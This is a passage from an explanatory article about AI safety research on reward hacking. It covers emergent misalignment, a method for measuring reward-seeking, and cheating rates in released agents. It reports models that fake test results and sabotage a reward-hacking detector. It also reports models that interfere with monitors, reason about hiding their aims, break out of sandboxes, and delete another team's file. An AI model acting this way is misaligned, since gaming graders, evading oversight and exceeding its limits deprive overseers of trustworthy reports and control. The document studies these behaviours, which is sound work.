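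The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, chosen because the tricks worked there. The reward never favoured anything worse than faking a test result. But when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users and interfered with systems meant to monitor it. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned about hiding its real aims from its developers. In one test, the model was asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking and sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Researchers call this pattern *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also produces other kinds.

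One explanation is that the model was trained on many texts about people and programs that cheat, and the cheaters in those texts also tend to lie and act maliciously. An update that makes the model more likely to cheat may make it more likely to do those things as well.

Two of the three remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues found are stopping the model from hacking and giving it safety training on a wider range of situations. Ordinary preference training on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour continued when it worked as an agent.

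The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is permitted. Adding one line to the prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks. If the explanation above is right, this works because the model is following its instructions when it cheats, so training no longer strengthens the link between cheating and disobedience.

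Such a line is useful as a second defence because a developer can add it without knowing which environments have loopholes. But the model still exploits the loopholes instead of learning the task, and an explicit invitation to cheat may lead it to find them sooner. Repairing the environment avoids both problems.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a related experiment that followed the rollback and freeze described earlier. The company deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. The trained model strongly pursued high scores and took potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, for example, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's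 public models.

This is stronger evidence than the 2025 experiment in one respect, because the flaws arose by accident in ordinary development. But all 80 environments were flawed, a far larger share than Anthropic found in its production mix during the freeze. The earlier model had also had less reinforcement learning, so comparing the models from before and after this training doesn't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of extra training. The comparison with public models helps, since those models had plenty of reinforcement learning and still behaved better.

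### Measuring reward-seeking

A model can cheat out of habit, or because it has worked out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studies the second case. It calls a model *reward-seeking* if the model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor after release.

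Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may be repeating a trick without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

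Written reasoning like this is useful evidence but a poor measure, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers is also unreliable, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the belief by training on synthetic documents, such as invented papers and news articles:

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while a second authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.
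2. Another copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and a program counts how often each one uses comprehensions instead of loops.

If G is the grader, D the opposing authority and f the feature (here, comprehensions), the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f

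If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the grader gap is 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would score about 0, and one that always followed the other authority would score −100.

Both parts of the design are necessary. A single copy might write more comprehensions just because its documents mention them. Comparing two copies removes that effect, because both sets of documents discuss both styles. The model might also infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents prevent this by attributing the opposite preference to a user, a developer or, as a control, an invented EU regulation.

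Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The average grader gap on three coding-style features trended upward from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed near zero when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the model had not become more responsive to authority in general.

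The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on that belief. A model like this could do well on an honesty test because it infers the test rewards honesty, so its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading.

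Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the right authority each time. They then measured two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the hacker based on GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A gap of 86 means that, on average, copies taught to expect a reward for comprehensions used them at least 86% of the time, and copies taught the opposite used them at most 14% of the time. The second hacker was based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Its gap changed much less, and it had also learned to hack less thoroughly.

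The rise during training may not be universal. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find a rise. This was a course project on one model family, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. The evidence for a rise during ordinary training therefore comes from one o3 run.

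### Hacking that stayed narrow

Redwood's two models are also the main evidence against wider misbehaviour. Redwood trained them in 2026 with reinforcement learning only, on varied coding environments with loopholes. The models found the loopholes even though no document or prompt had told them that any existed. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment whose tests it couldn't overwrite, it replaced the command shell with a program that always signals success.

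In environments not used in training, both models tried to hack more often than they had before training. But both scored close to zero on six tests of misbehaviour from MacDiarmid and colleagues, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The one exception was a test for interfering with a monitor, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed, as it had before training.

The researchers then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by doing the opposite of inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt forbidding all reward hacking and describing it as a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Hacking fell briefly, then recovered because it still earned reward. None of the attempts the researchers read mentioned the new prompt, and the models' scores on the wider tests hardly changed. This suggests that cheating against explicit orders is not enough to teach a model that it is a bad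 character.

The model with a grader gap of 86 points probably behaved well elsewhere because the tests for sabotage and malice offered no obvious reward. A model that follows its grader would not have gained any by misbehaving. Redwood's researchers doubted that the models had learned a general drive for reward, because the models often gave up after one attempted exploit in unfamiliar environments. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file with the reward function, though they exploited it when they found it. Højmark and colleagues' method removes the need for this search by teaching the model directly what the grader rewards. Together, the results suggest that a model follows a reward it has identified, but doesn't search very hard for one.

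The experiment had limits. Nearly all the environments involved software, Kimi K2.5 was hard to train, and a longer run might have had a stronger effect.

In a 2026 replication of earlier work, the UK AI Security Institute trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of several sizes on competitive programming problems with three known hacks. The models reliably learned to cheat, but only some models misbehaved more widely, and only in some runs, mostly by interfering with a monitor or framing a colleague. Even in the worst runs, the overall misbehaviour score was only about 4% to 12%. The institute also found that the automatic judges used in earlier work sometimes counted confused or garbled answers as malicious, so it switched to a stricter judge. Some of the effects reported in small open models may therefore be due to judging errors.

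### What may explain the difference

The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Models | How the model knew the hacks | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | An Anthropic model | Documents or prompts | Strong and consistent |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents or prompts | Some, inconsistent |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Found them in training | Close to none |

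The documents are a plausible cause of the effect but not a necessary one, because the effect also appeared when prompts replaced them. A model that has read about "reward hacking" as a named form of misconduct may connect its own cheating with everything else it has read about misconduct, whereas a model that finds a trick by trial and error may treat it as another way to complete the task. A prompt that describes the hacks might have the same influence as the documents.

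Redwood's researchers tested whether GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are resistant to emergent misalignment by fine-tuning both on examples of insecure code, which earlier work had shown to cause it. Both became misaligned. Reinforcement learning may still affect them differently, because the model learns from its own attempts, which are initially consistent with its character, rather than from text that something else wrote.

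The variety of hacks may matter too. In the replication, two or three tricks always worked, so cheating was a single habit that could become part of the model's character. Redwood's models needed many different tricks and may have learned them as separate tools. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, and they had expected the opposite.

Anthropic's August experiment suggests that how much the findings disagree depends on the tests. The model in that experiment did harmful things in pursuit of a score when harm helped it succeed. This is compatible with Redwood's finding that models behave normally without an obvious reward. The malice that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in the absence of any reward remains in dispute. Harm in pursuit of a score is less disputed, and it is serious enough to concern developers because agents usually work on tasks with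 a visible measure of success.

### How training pressure changes a trait

Experiments like these compare a model before and after training, so they can't show which part of the training made a behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for identifying this, called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. A trait is any feature of behaviour that can become more or less frequent, such as attempting a hack or reasoning about the grader. The framework lets researchers measure the training pressures on a trait instead of relying on verbal arguments. Its developers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

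A separate derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) illustrates the kind of pressure involved. In one update, the probability π of an attempt changes by about

Δπ = ηπf + noise

where η is the learning rate and f measures how strongly training favours the attempt. This has the form of the equations that biologists use for competing species, in which growth depends on both fitness and current numbers. The value of f comes from rewarded attempts at all the training prompts, each weighted by how much learning from it affects the attempt in question. Reward for cheating on one task can therefore raise the probability of cheating on another, or of something that merely resembles cheating from the network's point of view.

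In the simplest case, each attempt's f is just its own advantage. If a share p of attempts has a trait, adding up the changes gives

Δp = ηp(1 − p)(average advantage with the trait − average advantage without it)

For the same difference in advantage, a trait grows in proportion to the share of attempts that have it multiplied by the share that don't. A trait found in half of all attempts therefore grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01. This means a model that almost never cheats can seem safe for a long time during training before its rate of cheating climbs quickly.

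A trait can also spread because it appears in attempts that earn reward for another reason, as with the trigger phrases described earlier. Reasoning about the grader could spread this way. Inoculation prompting doesn't reduce the advantage of a hack, so if it works, it must change which other traits are reinforced along with the hack or how much the update affects behavior on other prompts.

*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. Training reinforces a trick that works in one environment only in that environment, but it can reinforce reasoning about what the grader rewards in all of them. In the toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Variety might therefore keep a model from learning a cheating character, as Redwood's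 researchers suggest, and still make it more reward-seeking. Neither idea has been tested directly in a large model.

### Cheating rates in released models

Public figures on how often released models cheat became available in December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds the figures for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

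| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios across 11 environments, in which cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

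We can't conclude from these figures that the developers at the bottom of the table trained on worse rewards, partly because cheating rates depend so much on the test and the wording of the prompt. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. The rewards that trained these models were the same under every prompt, yet a prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, while four models cheated more under stricter wording.

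A model can also learn to cheat from the worked examples it imitates before reinforcement learning, as in the Countdown-Code experiments. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two unwanted traits of a Gemini model, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the model that had written its worked examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the examples removed the traits, but deleting those examples did not. A released model whose own rewards were all sound may therefore still inherit a trait from the model that wrote its examples, if that model's rewards were flawed. Conversely, later safety training can hide or remove a habit that the rewards did teach.

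Separating these causes requires the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which most developers keep private. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops Olmo, described how the interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's fully open training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test targeted fixes. That work dealt with preference training, but a developer could study a flawed reward in a similar way by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the suspect environments and one with repaired versions, and comparing how often each cheats on tasks new to both.
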